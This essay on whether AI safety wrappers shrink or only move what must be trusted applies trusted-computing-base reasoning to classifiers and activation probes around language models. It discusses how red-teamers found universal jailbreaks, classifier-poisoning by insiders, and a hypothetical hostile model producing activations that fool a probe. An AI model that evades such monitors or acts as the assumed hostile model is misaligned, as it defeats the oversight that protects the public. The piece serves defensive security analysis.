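# Do safety wrappers around AI models shrink what must be trusted, or only move it?

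## What a trusted computing base is and how to count it

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually put other components, called wrappers, around the model, which is called the guarded model. A classifier, which is a trained model that scores text as allowed or prohibited, may screen the questions going in and the answers coming out. A second AI model may review the actions that the guarded model proposes, and ordinary software may deny the guarded model permission to make a payment or delete a file. Developers add wrappers so that safety does not depend on the guarded model, whose inner workings nobody can yet inspect in full. The parts of a system that its safety does depend on are its trusted computing base (TCB), a term used in computer security since the 1980s.

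Suppose the owner of a chemistry assistant has one rule, "no dangerous answers". At first the owner has only the model, which its developer trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the rule holds as long as the model refuses. The owner then adds a filter, a classifier that reads each answer before the user sees it and withholds any that scores above a set threshold. The rule may now depend on less than before, because the filter can withhold a dangerous answer when the model fails to refuse. But there are also two components to build and maintain instead of one. And if the owner no longer trusts the model at all, the rule depends on the filter alone, and trust has only moved from one component to the other. Which description is right depends on assumptions that people seldom write down.

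The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, a scheme for rating commercial computers. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. A security policy is a rule about what must never happen, such as "no payment to an unverified account". Designers must draw the TCB's boundary so that whatever lies outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection", meaning that the policy still holds even if those parts crash or come under an attacker's control. The TCB doesn't have to be small, and may be a compact kernel or the whole computer. The department also allowed for a "front-end security filter", a process that checks data against a policy before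 the data leave the system or as they arrive, which fairly describes the filter on the chemistry assistant.

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Calling a component trusted is therefore closer to a complaint than to praise. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts these definitions from the US National Security Agency and gives the example of an agency employee caught in an airport toilet selling cryptographic keys to a Chinese diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy. Since nobody can observe that a component will never fail, in practice "trustworthy" has to mean that there is good evidence it works. The filter on the chemistry assistant becomes trusted on the day the owner switches it on, but making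 it trustworthy takes longer.

Some recent writing on AI blurs the distinction between what a security policy depends on and what an attacker cannot influence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines the TCB as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence, and observes that today's AI agents have a TCB built on language models, which behave unpredictably. It is hard to see how a language model that reads an attacker's text could belong to the TCB under that definition. Under the 1985 definition, the model belongs because the policy depends on it, however badly it resists influence.

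### The reference monitor and two warnings from 1972

The Orange Book's idea of a good TCB goes back to James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which reported an expert panel's findings for the US Air Force. The Air Force had not solved the problem of letting people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them could write and run their own programs on it. The panel assumed that one of these users was malicious. It proposed the reference monitor, a checker that every program must go through to reach data, devices or other programs. The monitor compares each request with a list of what the user may do. This list amounts to a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

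The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Because it must run on every request, any programs exempt from its check are part of the security apparatus, so they must also resist tampering and be small enough to analyse.

James Anderson used GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer, to show how a real system fails. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not cover every request. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

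AI wrappers face the same difficulty. *Kairos* (2026) applies the three requirements to a monitor around an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent can affect the outside world only through a few channels for files, network traffic and control, all of which pass through the monitor. The TCB then consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, but not the model. This assumes that no other channels exist. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes a similar system, calls ensuring this "an operational challenge, not a theoretical one", because agents in real companies may already hold passwords or have direct access to files.

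In his report, James Anderson also warned against adding security late, which is what anyone who adds a wrapper to an existing system does. Unless designers build security into a system from the start, he wrote, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". People add patches wherever they think of them, and nobody can tell whether every part that needs a control has one. According to the Department of Defense, when designers add security mechanisms afterwards, the TCB "extends to cover much of the entire system". No test of anything so complex is exhaustive, so the available evidence that it is secure is weak.

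This is a serious problem for wrappers, nearly all of which are late additions, but a late addition can sometimes reduce what must be trusted. *Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006) describes "trusted wrappers" that let a secure system reuse old code without trusting it, and Weinhold (2014), in *Reducing Size and Complexity of the Security-Critical Code Base of File Systems*, built one around an ordinary file system. File systems run to tens of thousands of lines of code and have a long record of defects. Weinhold's small trusted layer encrypts the data and protects its integrity before the ordinary file system stores it. The old code never holds a readable file and cannot alter one unnoticed, so the system does not have to rely on it for secrecy or integrity. The layer also has an advantage over the chemistry filter, because one can state mathematically what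 it means for a stored file to be unaltered, and nobody has such a definition of a "dangerous answer".

The other warning concerns "tiger teams", groups of experts whom an organisation invites to break into its own system, a practice AI developers now call red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but James Anderson argued that after an unsuccessful one, people can say only that "the security state of the system is unknown", because the outcome depends so heavily on who was on the team. In 1972 this concern was partly hypothetical, because no known tiger team had yet failed.

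He was perhaps a little too severe. In *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson treats assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, based on evidence such as failure statistics, bug reports and insurance claims. A failed attack by a strong team can change that estimate, but it cannot show that the system will never fail in that way, which is the standard a security policy sets.

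### What a small trusted computing base buys

The best evidence for keeping a trusted computing base small comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a group in Australia proved correct in 2009. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could, including file systems and device drivers, into ordinary programs without that control. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, report that 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code remained. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines and estimates from standard defect rates that they contain thousands of faults.

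The proof has three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, the middle layer is a more detailed specification of how the kernel does it, and the bottom layer is the C code. The researchers proved that each lower layer refines the one above it, meaning that the upper layer permits anything the lower layer can do. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification. They modelled the programs running on top of the kernel as free to do anything, so the result covers buggy and malicious programs too. An owner would want the same kind of guarantee when running an untrusted AI model.

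This took about 200,000 lines of computer-checked proof, or about 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the total effort, including design and a good deal of new research, at about 25 person-years. Smaller figures, such as 11 person-years, cover only the kernel-specific proof. The work found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to 16 that testing and student projects had already found. Heiser reports that the effort rises with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years instead of 11 for the kernel-specific proof.

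A proof moves trust as well as removing it. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that theirs took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" but left people to worry about the specification and the assumptions. In 2009 they assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code all worked correctly. The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) describes automatic tools that prove, for each compiled kernel, that the machine code means the same as the C. On processors that support this check, nobody has to trust the compiler any longer. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of boot code, although the team once verified an earlier version of the boot code.

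The limits of seL4's proof have been quite an accurate guide to where defects would appear. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have been found in every class of unverified code. In July 2026 the release notes for seL4 (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The fault was in cache maintenance, which the proof assumes is correct. These reports come from the project itself, but a project trying to flatter itself would probably have left out the critical crash.

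The specification must also require the right behaviour. The team has separately proved that a kernel that meets it prevents programs from changing or reading each other's data without authorisation. In 2026, the seL4 project announced that the secrecy part of that proof was complete for 64-bit Arm processors.

### Failure sets

Counting a TCB starts with a list of components. A group of components is a failure set if the policy could break when every member misbehaves as badly as it can and everything else works as intended, but would hold if any one member behaved. The TCB is every component that appears in at least one failure set.

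Ross Anderson gives the example of a bank policy that requires two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. Suppose the aim is to prevent improper payments of that size. Two crooked managers can defeat that aim together but one cannot, so {manager A, manager B} is a failure set. So is {payment software}, because software that ignores missing signatures can release an improper payment without either manager's help, and requiring a second signature does not prevent this.

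The chemistry assistant works the same way. With the model alone, the policy "no dangerous answers" has the failure set {model}. With the filter added, a dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter passes it, so the failure set becomes {model, filter}. This count is right if the owner still partly relies on the model, for example because its training makes it refuse most dangerous requests. The gain then depends on how often both fail on the same answer, which the owner would need to measure.

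Now suppose the owner assumes that the model is hostile and will write a dangerous answer whenever it can. Because its misbehaviour is already assumed, the model drops out of the set, leaving {filter}, and trust moves from the model to the filter. The machines and software are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the owner has any grounds for relying on the model.

Whoever controls the server can send users any text, so {server} is a failure set with or without the filter. The count assumes that the filter can only withhold answers. If it could rewrite them, it could produce a dangerous answer on its own, and {filter} would be a failure set even if the model behaved perfectly.

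Moving trust can be worthwhile even when the total stays the same, if the new location is easier to check. The designers of seL4 moved decisions about allocating memory out of the kernel and into an ordinary program. Klein and colleagues point out that memory allocation is still "part of the trusted computing base", but that engineers can now verify it separately.

### Four measures

So changing the failure set from {model} to {filter} reduces what must be trusted only if the filter is better than the model on four measures: its size, everything it depends on, the kind of evidence for it, and who can alter it. If the filter is better on some and worse on others, the trust has moved, and the owner has to argue that the exchange was worthwhile.

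The size of a TCB matters because it limits how thoroughly the TCB can be analyzed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a TCB of five parts for AI agents, including a parser, a policy engine and an audit log, and bars language models from all five. *AgentKernel*, by contrast, describes its TCB as large and as including two classifiers built on language models, and it raises the question of whether one of them could be removed. Size is a weaker guide for neural networks than for code, because people cannot read even a filter with a hundredth of the model's parameters line by line, as they can a kernel.

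The count also includes whatever the component depends on. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, gives an unusually candid list of what it trusts: its own managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when approving a request. The chemistry filter's list would include its training data, its threshold setting and the code that passes answers to it. A small filter with a long list of dependencies may reduce what must be trusted by less than its size suggests, as seL4 did while it depended on GCC.

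The evidence for trusting a component can be a proof, an exhaustive test or a sampled test. A proof covers every case, within its assumptions. An exhaustive test also covers every case, by trying them all, but is feasible only when there are few. A permission check with ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, has 1,024 cases. A sampled test tries some cases and infers the rest. A classifier that reads answers of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, so it can only be tested by sampling. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* says nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The model being guarded has also only been tested by sampling, so on this measure a classifier is often no better than the model.

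Designers most often forget to consider who can alter the component. James Anderson worried about "trap doors", hidden ways past the controls that a programmer or maintainer might insert, and concluded that everyone who designed or maintained the software beneath a secure system had to hold a clearance. Today, the company that supplies the model is in a similar position. *Kairos* has to assume that this company does not collude with the attacker, unless the model runs inside the isolated environment. In the chemistry case, if one team can retrain the model and change the filter's threshold, a single careless or dishonest member can defeat both.

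### The count depends on the policy

A system has a different TCB for each security goal. Weinhold counted separately for secrecy, integrity and the ability to recover files after a loss, because an ordinary file system that holds only encrypted data cannot read the data but can still destroy it.

The chemistry assistant's owner presumably also wants it to be useful, so a second policy is that every legitimate question gets an answer. Before the filter was added, the only failure set for this policy was {model}. Now the filter can also violate the policy on its own by withholding a good answer, so it is part of the TCB for this policy even though it does nothing to enforce it.

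| Policy | Model alone | With filter, model partly relied on | With filter, model assumed hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous answers | {model} | {model, filter} | {filter} |
| No legitimate question goes unanswered | {model} | {model} and {filter} | already broken |

The last cell is a problem because a hostile model can decline to help, and no filter can supply the answer it withholds. An owner who treats the model as hostile under the first policy still relies on it to cooperate under the second. Each additional policy needs its own count. For example, the filter reads every answer, so if it can store or transmit what it reads, it can also break a policy that conversations stay private.

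If the owner lowers the filter's threshold, the filter will miss fewer dangerous answers but raise more false alarms over harmless ones. This makes it more trustworthy for the first policy in the table and less trustworthy for the second.

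## Trained classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a real counterpart to the chemistry assistant's filter. The company surrounds some of its Claude models with these classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has described two generations of them in detail and counted how often paid testers got past them, so we can say fairly precisely what such a filter depends on and how good the evidence for it is.

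### From a list of rules to a working filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a document they call a constitution, which lists in ordinary English the kinds of content to allow and prohibit. For chemical weapons, the prohibited content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the allowed categories, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

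The researchers then generate training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, which its developer has not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the dangerous ones. This model writes questions in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any examples in which the first one still refused. The researchers then create more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model past its safeguards. They also add harmless questions from outside contractors.

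The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a narrow task. In 2025 the researchers made two classifiers this way, one to read the user's input and one to read the model's output. The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, since users expect to see an answer as it is written. Suppose the finished answer has T tokens and a label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise. After each token k, the classifier estimates p(y = 1 | first k tokens), the probability that the whole answer is harmful. Training adds up the error of this estimate over every k from 1 to T and adjusts the classifier to reduce the total.

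In use, the system cuts off an answer at the first token where the estimate passes the threshold. It cannot reverse that decision, so the highest estimate reached anywhere in an answer determines whether it is cut off. The researchers therefore gradually shifted the training from the estimate at each token to the running maximum. A long harmless answer probably has more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one.

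The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, false alarms could rise by no more than half a percentage point on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The number of missed attacks therefore depended on the false-alarm limits, which were set first.

The first results were encouraging, but they came from more than one system. A prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attack by 183 active testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the prohibited questions. That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website. A later version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample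 of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. During a week-long public test of a guarded model in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 design used separate classifiers for questions and answers. The output classifier never saw the question, so it could miss a dangerous answer that looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the question and then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time as it is generated, with the question still in view. The existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, did this well enough without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier,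 so the new arrangement took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The first stage reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second stage fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage is about a third of the size of the second, so if the second uses one unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. Together with newer base models and more efficient software, the two-stage design cut the joint classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The first stage can flag exchanges on weak suspicion because the second stage checks them, and the user notices nothing if the second stage clears them.

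In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the system averages the two scores.

In the 2025 design, either classifier could stop an exchange, so a dangerous answer reached the user only if the model wrote it and both classifiers missed it. The failure set was {model, input classifier, output classifier}. The two-stage system withholds an answer only when both stages flag it, so a miss by either one lets the answer through. It has two smaller failure sets, {model, first stage} and {model, second stage}. By this count the newer design is weaker, since fewer things have to go wrong. It may still be safer if each stage misses much less than the old classifiers did, but only testing can show whether they do.

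### What the red-team counts establish

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system. They were given access to the guarded model and eight questions about weapons, and had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer against a checklist built from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, and they report how many of these the testers found per thousand queries.

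The counts are small, so chance could account for much of the difference between systems. If every query has the same tiny probability of producing a vulnerability, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number λ, the probability of finding exactly n is e^(−λ)λ^n/n!. A 95% interval contains the values of λ that are consistent with the observed count, which for two finds are those from 0.24 to 7.22. The last column of this table shows the limits for each count divided by the number of queries, calculated from the counts that Cunningham and colleagues report.

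| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

All four intervals overlap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the joint classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, which matches the two rates. But if the joint classifier were no better than the old pair, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving at the usual 5% significance level, the testers would have needed to send each system roughly 2.4 million queries.

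The three newer systems all read question and answer together, so pooling their results helps. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the underlying rates were equal, a result at least this favorable to the newer systems would occur only about 4.5% of the time, which is moderate evidence that joint reading is an improvement. The counts give almost no reason to rank the three newer systems against one another, including the final one, whose rate would have doubled with one more vulnerability.

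Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because a tester may spend days on one idea and send thousands of related queries, so finds are unlikely to be independent. The conditions also changed between rounds. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the joint and two-stage classifiers guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. From the two-stage round onward, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those last changes should have made the testers more effective, so the counts may somewhat understate how good the newer systems are.

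In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but this overstates the newest design's contribution to the improvement. Their own rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the two-stage classifier refused 0.036%, which is below the final system's rate.

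Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. By the same Poisson reasoning, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work. A bounty programme also attracts only some of the people who might attack. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. James Anderson's complaint that a tiger team's results depend on who is on the team largely applies here too.

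### What the classifier itself depends on

Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of their testers' prompts through several versions of the system to see how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from the guarded model's own training. A model not trained to refuse gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the normal model to about 14%. The figure was 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The model's training therefore removed about 2 of the 16 percentage points, and the classifiers removed nearly all of the rest.

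The testers wrote these prompts to get past a guarded model, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users, whose harmful requests the model may well refuse reliably. But the owner should probably not count on the model to refuse determined attackers. With a single classifier, the failure set is then close to {classifier}, and trust has mostly moved to the classifier.

The trust has moved to more than one component. The first is the constitution, because the classifier learns from examples generated from it. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous technique, the generator has no instruction to write examples of it, and whether the classifier catches it depends on luck and on how closely it resembles the examples the classifier was trained on.

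The classifier also depends on the helpful-only model that writes its training examples. If that model is inaccurate about what a dangerous answer in some field looks like, it will write poor examples, and the classifier will learn from them. The labels come from the same process, so an answer that was supposed to be harmful but is useless still enters the training set labeled as harmful unless somebody catches the mistake.

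The classifier's base model must also be trusted, and in every version that Anthropic describes in detail, it comes from the same company as the model it guards. In the 2025 prototype, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Later systems used the smaller Haiku models to guard Sonnet and Opus. Models from one family may share training data and therefore blind spots, so a disguise that gets past the guarded model might be more likely than average to get past the classifier too.

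The threshold is a single number, but anyone who can change it can switch the filter off. Tampering with the training pipeline is a less visible way to do the same thing. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that an insider who could alter a small part of the training data could probably plant a hidden weakness without red-teamers noticing.

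The ordinary software that connects the classifier to the model must also be trusted. During the 2025 tests, one report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. If the model would write a dangerous answer, a failure in the connecting software was therefore enough to let harmful text through, however good the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues met the same kind of problem and concluded that "infrastructure reliability is a security requirement".

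The classifier compares well with the model it guards on only some of the four measures from the previous section. It is usually smaller, and its job is much narrower. It produces a score, so the worst it can do is misjudge an exchange, whereas the model can write anything. But the classifier is still a language model, and when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. The designers of seL4 made their kernel easier to trust by taking things out of it, but on this evidence, shrinking a classifier makes it worse at catching attacks.

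The classifier depends on many things, as the count shows, and like the model, it has been tested only on a sample of possible inputs. The same company trains both, so their separation is only as good as the company's internal controls on who may change the constitution, the training data and the threshold.

### Can a filter that is usually right anchor security?

Computer security has traditionally relied on components that behave the same way every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs it as a program. Nobody would want to build a defence on a processor that enforced this only most of the time. A monitor that refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time has the same defect, because attackers can look for requests it fails to refuse.

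If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. The real situation is worse in one respect, because a classifier's misses aren't random, and an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it and share it. The final system's record of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries means that such a phrasing takes longer to find, but attackers can still reuse and share it once they have it.

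Cryptography and classifiers both fail with some probability, but the probabilities are worked out differently. Someone who guesses a 128-bit key at random has one chance in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, of being right, and banks rely on such odds. Cryptographers start from a stated assumption, for example that no one with realistic computing power can factor a sufficiently large number, and derive from it how hard the system is to break. They can also lengthen the key, which adds little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* finds nothing comparable for AI agents, where "it is unclear what the security assumption could be". A classifier's error rate is an average over the attacks that somebody happened to try, so it may not hold for new ones.

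The contrast makes cryptography look a little more certain than it is. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because capable mathematicians have worked on the problem for decades without finding a fast method, which is a kind of red-teaming. But they have all attacked the same public problem, so each failure adds to the evidence that it is hard. Anthropic's testers attacked four different systems, and hours spent on one are only weak evidence about the next.

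The objection therefore defeats any claim that a classifier guarantees a "this must never happen" policy, but it leaves room for a weaker claim. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend that a rule about what text means or does should state a tolerated error rate for a named kind of use and a named adversary. They point out that their impossibility proofs set no minimum for the average error. For Anthropic's final system, such a claim would be respectable but limited to a particular group of people. The adversary would be a bounty hunter with a top prize of $35,000, and the rate would be at most about three serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries.

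Anthropic concedes that some jailbreaks will get past the classifiers but argues that these take far more effort to find, and that developers can quickly adapt the constitution to cover new ones. A narrow classifier is easier to update than the general-purpose model it guards, because retraining that model could damage its other abilities.

There is decent evidence that attacks take more work. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions under the old pair of classifiers, and 100 hours on the only such attack against the joint classifier. The one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours of work and did not yield answers to all eight questions. Evading the classifiers may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion methods on Claude Opus 4 and gave it a difficult science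 test, on which it normally scores 74.2%. It scored 49% under one method and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find a method that reduces performance less.

The extra effort that classifiers impose matters most when the attacker is an amateur who needs correct help with every stage of a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If partial information were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that success at each step is independent. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because the same method works across steps, which is why Anthropic's testers were looking for one.

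Thirty or even a hundred hours is not much for a state or a well-funded group, and automated tools reduce the human share of the work. The outside experts' success against the two-stage version is one sign that the effort is manageable. Another is that people got around a later model's restrictions on helping with cyberattacks within days, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). The classifiers seem to increase the skilled work an attack takes from almost none to between days and weeks, which may be enough for a policy against casual misuse.

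The argument that classifiers can be retrained quickly is harder to assess, because Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during its public demonstration in 2025. The company says that in ordinary operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. This might well catch people who are still searching for a jailbreak, since they are likely to set off the classifiers many times first. It is less likely to catch someone who gets a finished method from another person and never sets them off, in which case Anthropic might not know that it needs to retrain.

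Retraining can also be slow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks spent rewriting a constitution, consulting experts, generating new data, and retraining and checking the classifier. The company was trying to reduce false alarms, and an urgent repair to a single weakness might take less time.

Each repair also makes the earlier evidence less relevant. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that a security assessment covers one version of the trusted components, and that changing them calls for a new assessment. The 1,736 hours of testing are evidence about the classifier Anthropic had at the time, and weaker evidence about a version retrained on different examples with a different threshold. Automated tests can check a new version in the meantime, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on them alone may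 fit the classifier to a limited set of cases. They recommend that people keep attacking the system at regular intervals, which adds recurring human work to a filter that now needs almost no computation.

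## Monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations

The first stage of Anthropic's final system is a linear probe, which uses the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it handles a conversation. The probe needs almost no computation because it uses these existing numbers instead of processing the text itself. Other monitors read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Both kinds of monitor use evidence from inside the guarded model, so they can detect things that never appear in its answer. They also depend on that model in a way that a text filter doesn't.

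### How a linear probe reaches a verdict

At each token t, the guarded model produces a list of activations, x_t. The probe multiplies every activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z_t = w · x_t + b

The sigmoid function then turns this sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 3 gives about 95%, and a sum of −3 gives about 5%.

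One odd token can produce a very high sum, so Cunningham and colleagues average the sums over the latest 16 tokens during training. If one token's sum is 10 and the other 15 tokens have sums of −1, the average is −0.31 and the probability is 42%. If all 16 sums are 2, the probability is 88%. When the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a moving average that favours recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

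The probe's weights come from training on labelled exchanges, and each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless question and only one turn dangerous, so counting every position equally would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. The researchers therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to e raised to the power of the averaged sum there. A position that averages 4 counts about 400 times as much as one that averages −2. A low score on the harmless opening of a dangerous exchange then adds almost nothing to the training error, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

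The labels were probabilities from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe can inherit that classifier's mistakes and any gaps in its constitution. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well.

When the probe passes an exchange to the second-stage text classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's sum plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so together they stop more attacks than either does alone. But the probe alone determines the outcome for the roughly 94.5% of traffic that never reaches the classifier.

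### A few thousand numbers on top of billions

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations at each layer. A probe on one layer therefore has 4,096 weights and one constant, or 4,097 parameters, which take up about 16 kilobytes. The model has about 8 billion parameters, roughly two million times as many.

Anthropic's probe is larger because it reads every layer, but it is still tiny. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations, so the probe has 188,416 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

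The probe is far smaller than any text classifier, but its weights are meaningful only for the activations of the model it was trained on. A weight is large because a particular activation in that model tended to be high when the text was harmful. If retraining the model moves that information elsewhere, the probe will still compute its sum correctly, but the result may no longer have much to do with harm. Trusting the probe therefore also means trusting the billions of parameters that compute its input, much as trusting seL4 once meant trusting a compiler.

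Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks when it read all of the model's layers, and it missed more as the researchers removed layers from its input. Making the probe depend on less of the model therefore also made it less accurate.

By a strict count, this dependence makes the guarded model a failure set on its own again. In the worst case, the model would write a dangerous answer while computing activations that the probe scores as harmless, and the text classifier would never receive the exchange. A text filter is less vulnerable to this because a dangerous answer has to convey its content through the text somehow, while activations don't have to follow the pattern that the probe learned.

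An owner may reasonably think that worst case is remote, since ordinary training doesn't target the probe. If so, the owner only needs the model to keep representing harm in roughly the same way. That is a weaker requirement than having the model refuse every dangerous request, and people can test whether the model meets it.

### When the guarded model changes

Developers often update their models, and several researchers have measured how well an unchanged probe works on the updated model. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

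In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the same probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that similarly small numerical changes, such as running a different number of requests at once, flipped fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts.

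Fine-tuning did much more damage. Between 43% and 54% of Duan's cases lost at least 0.05, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for a usable probe. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only seven fine-tuned versions of each model, three of which were near-duplicates of others. Still, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes on a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps.

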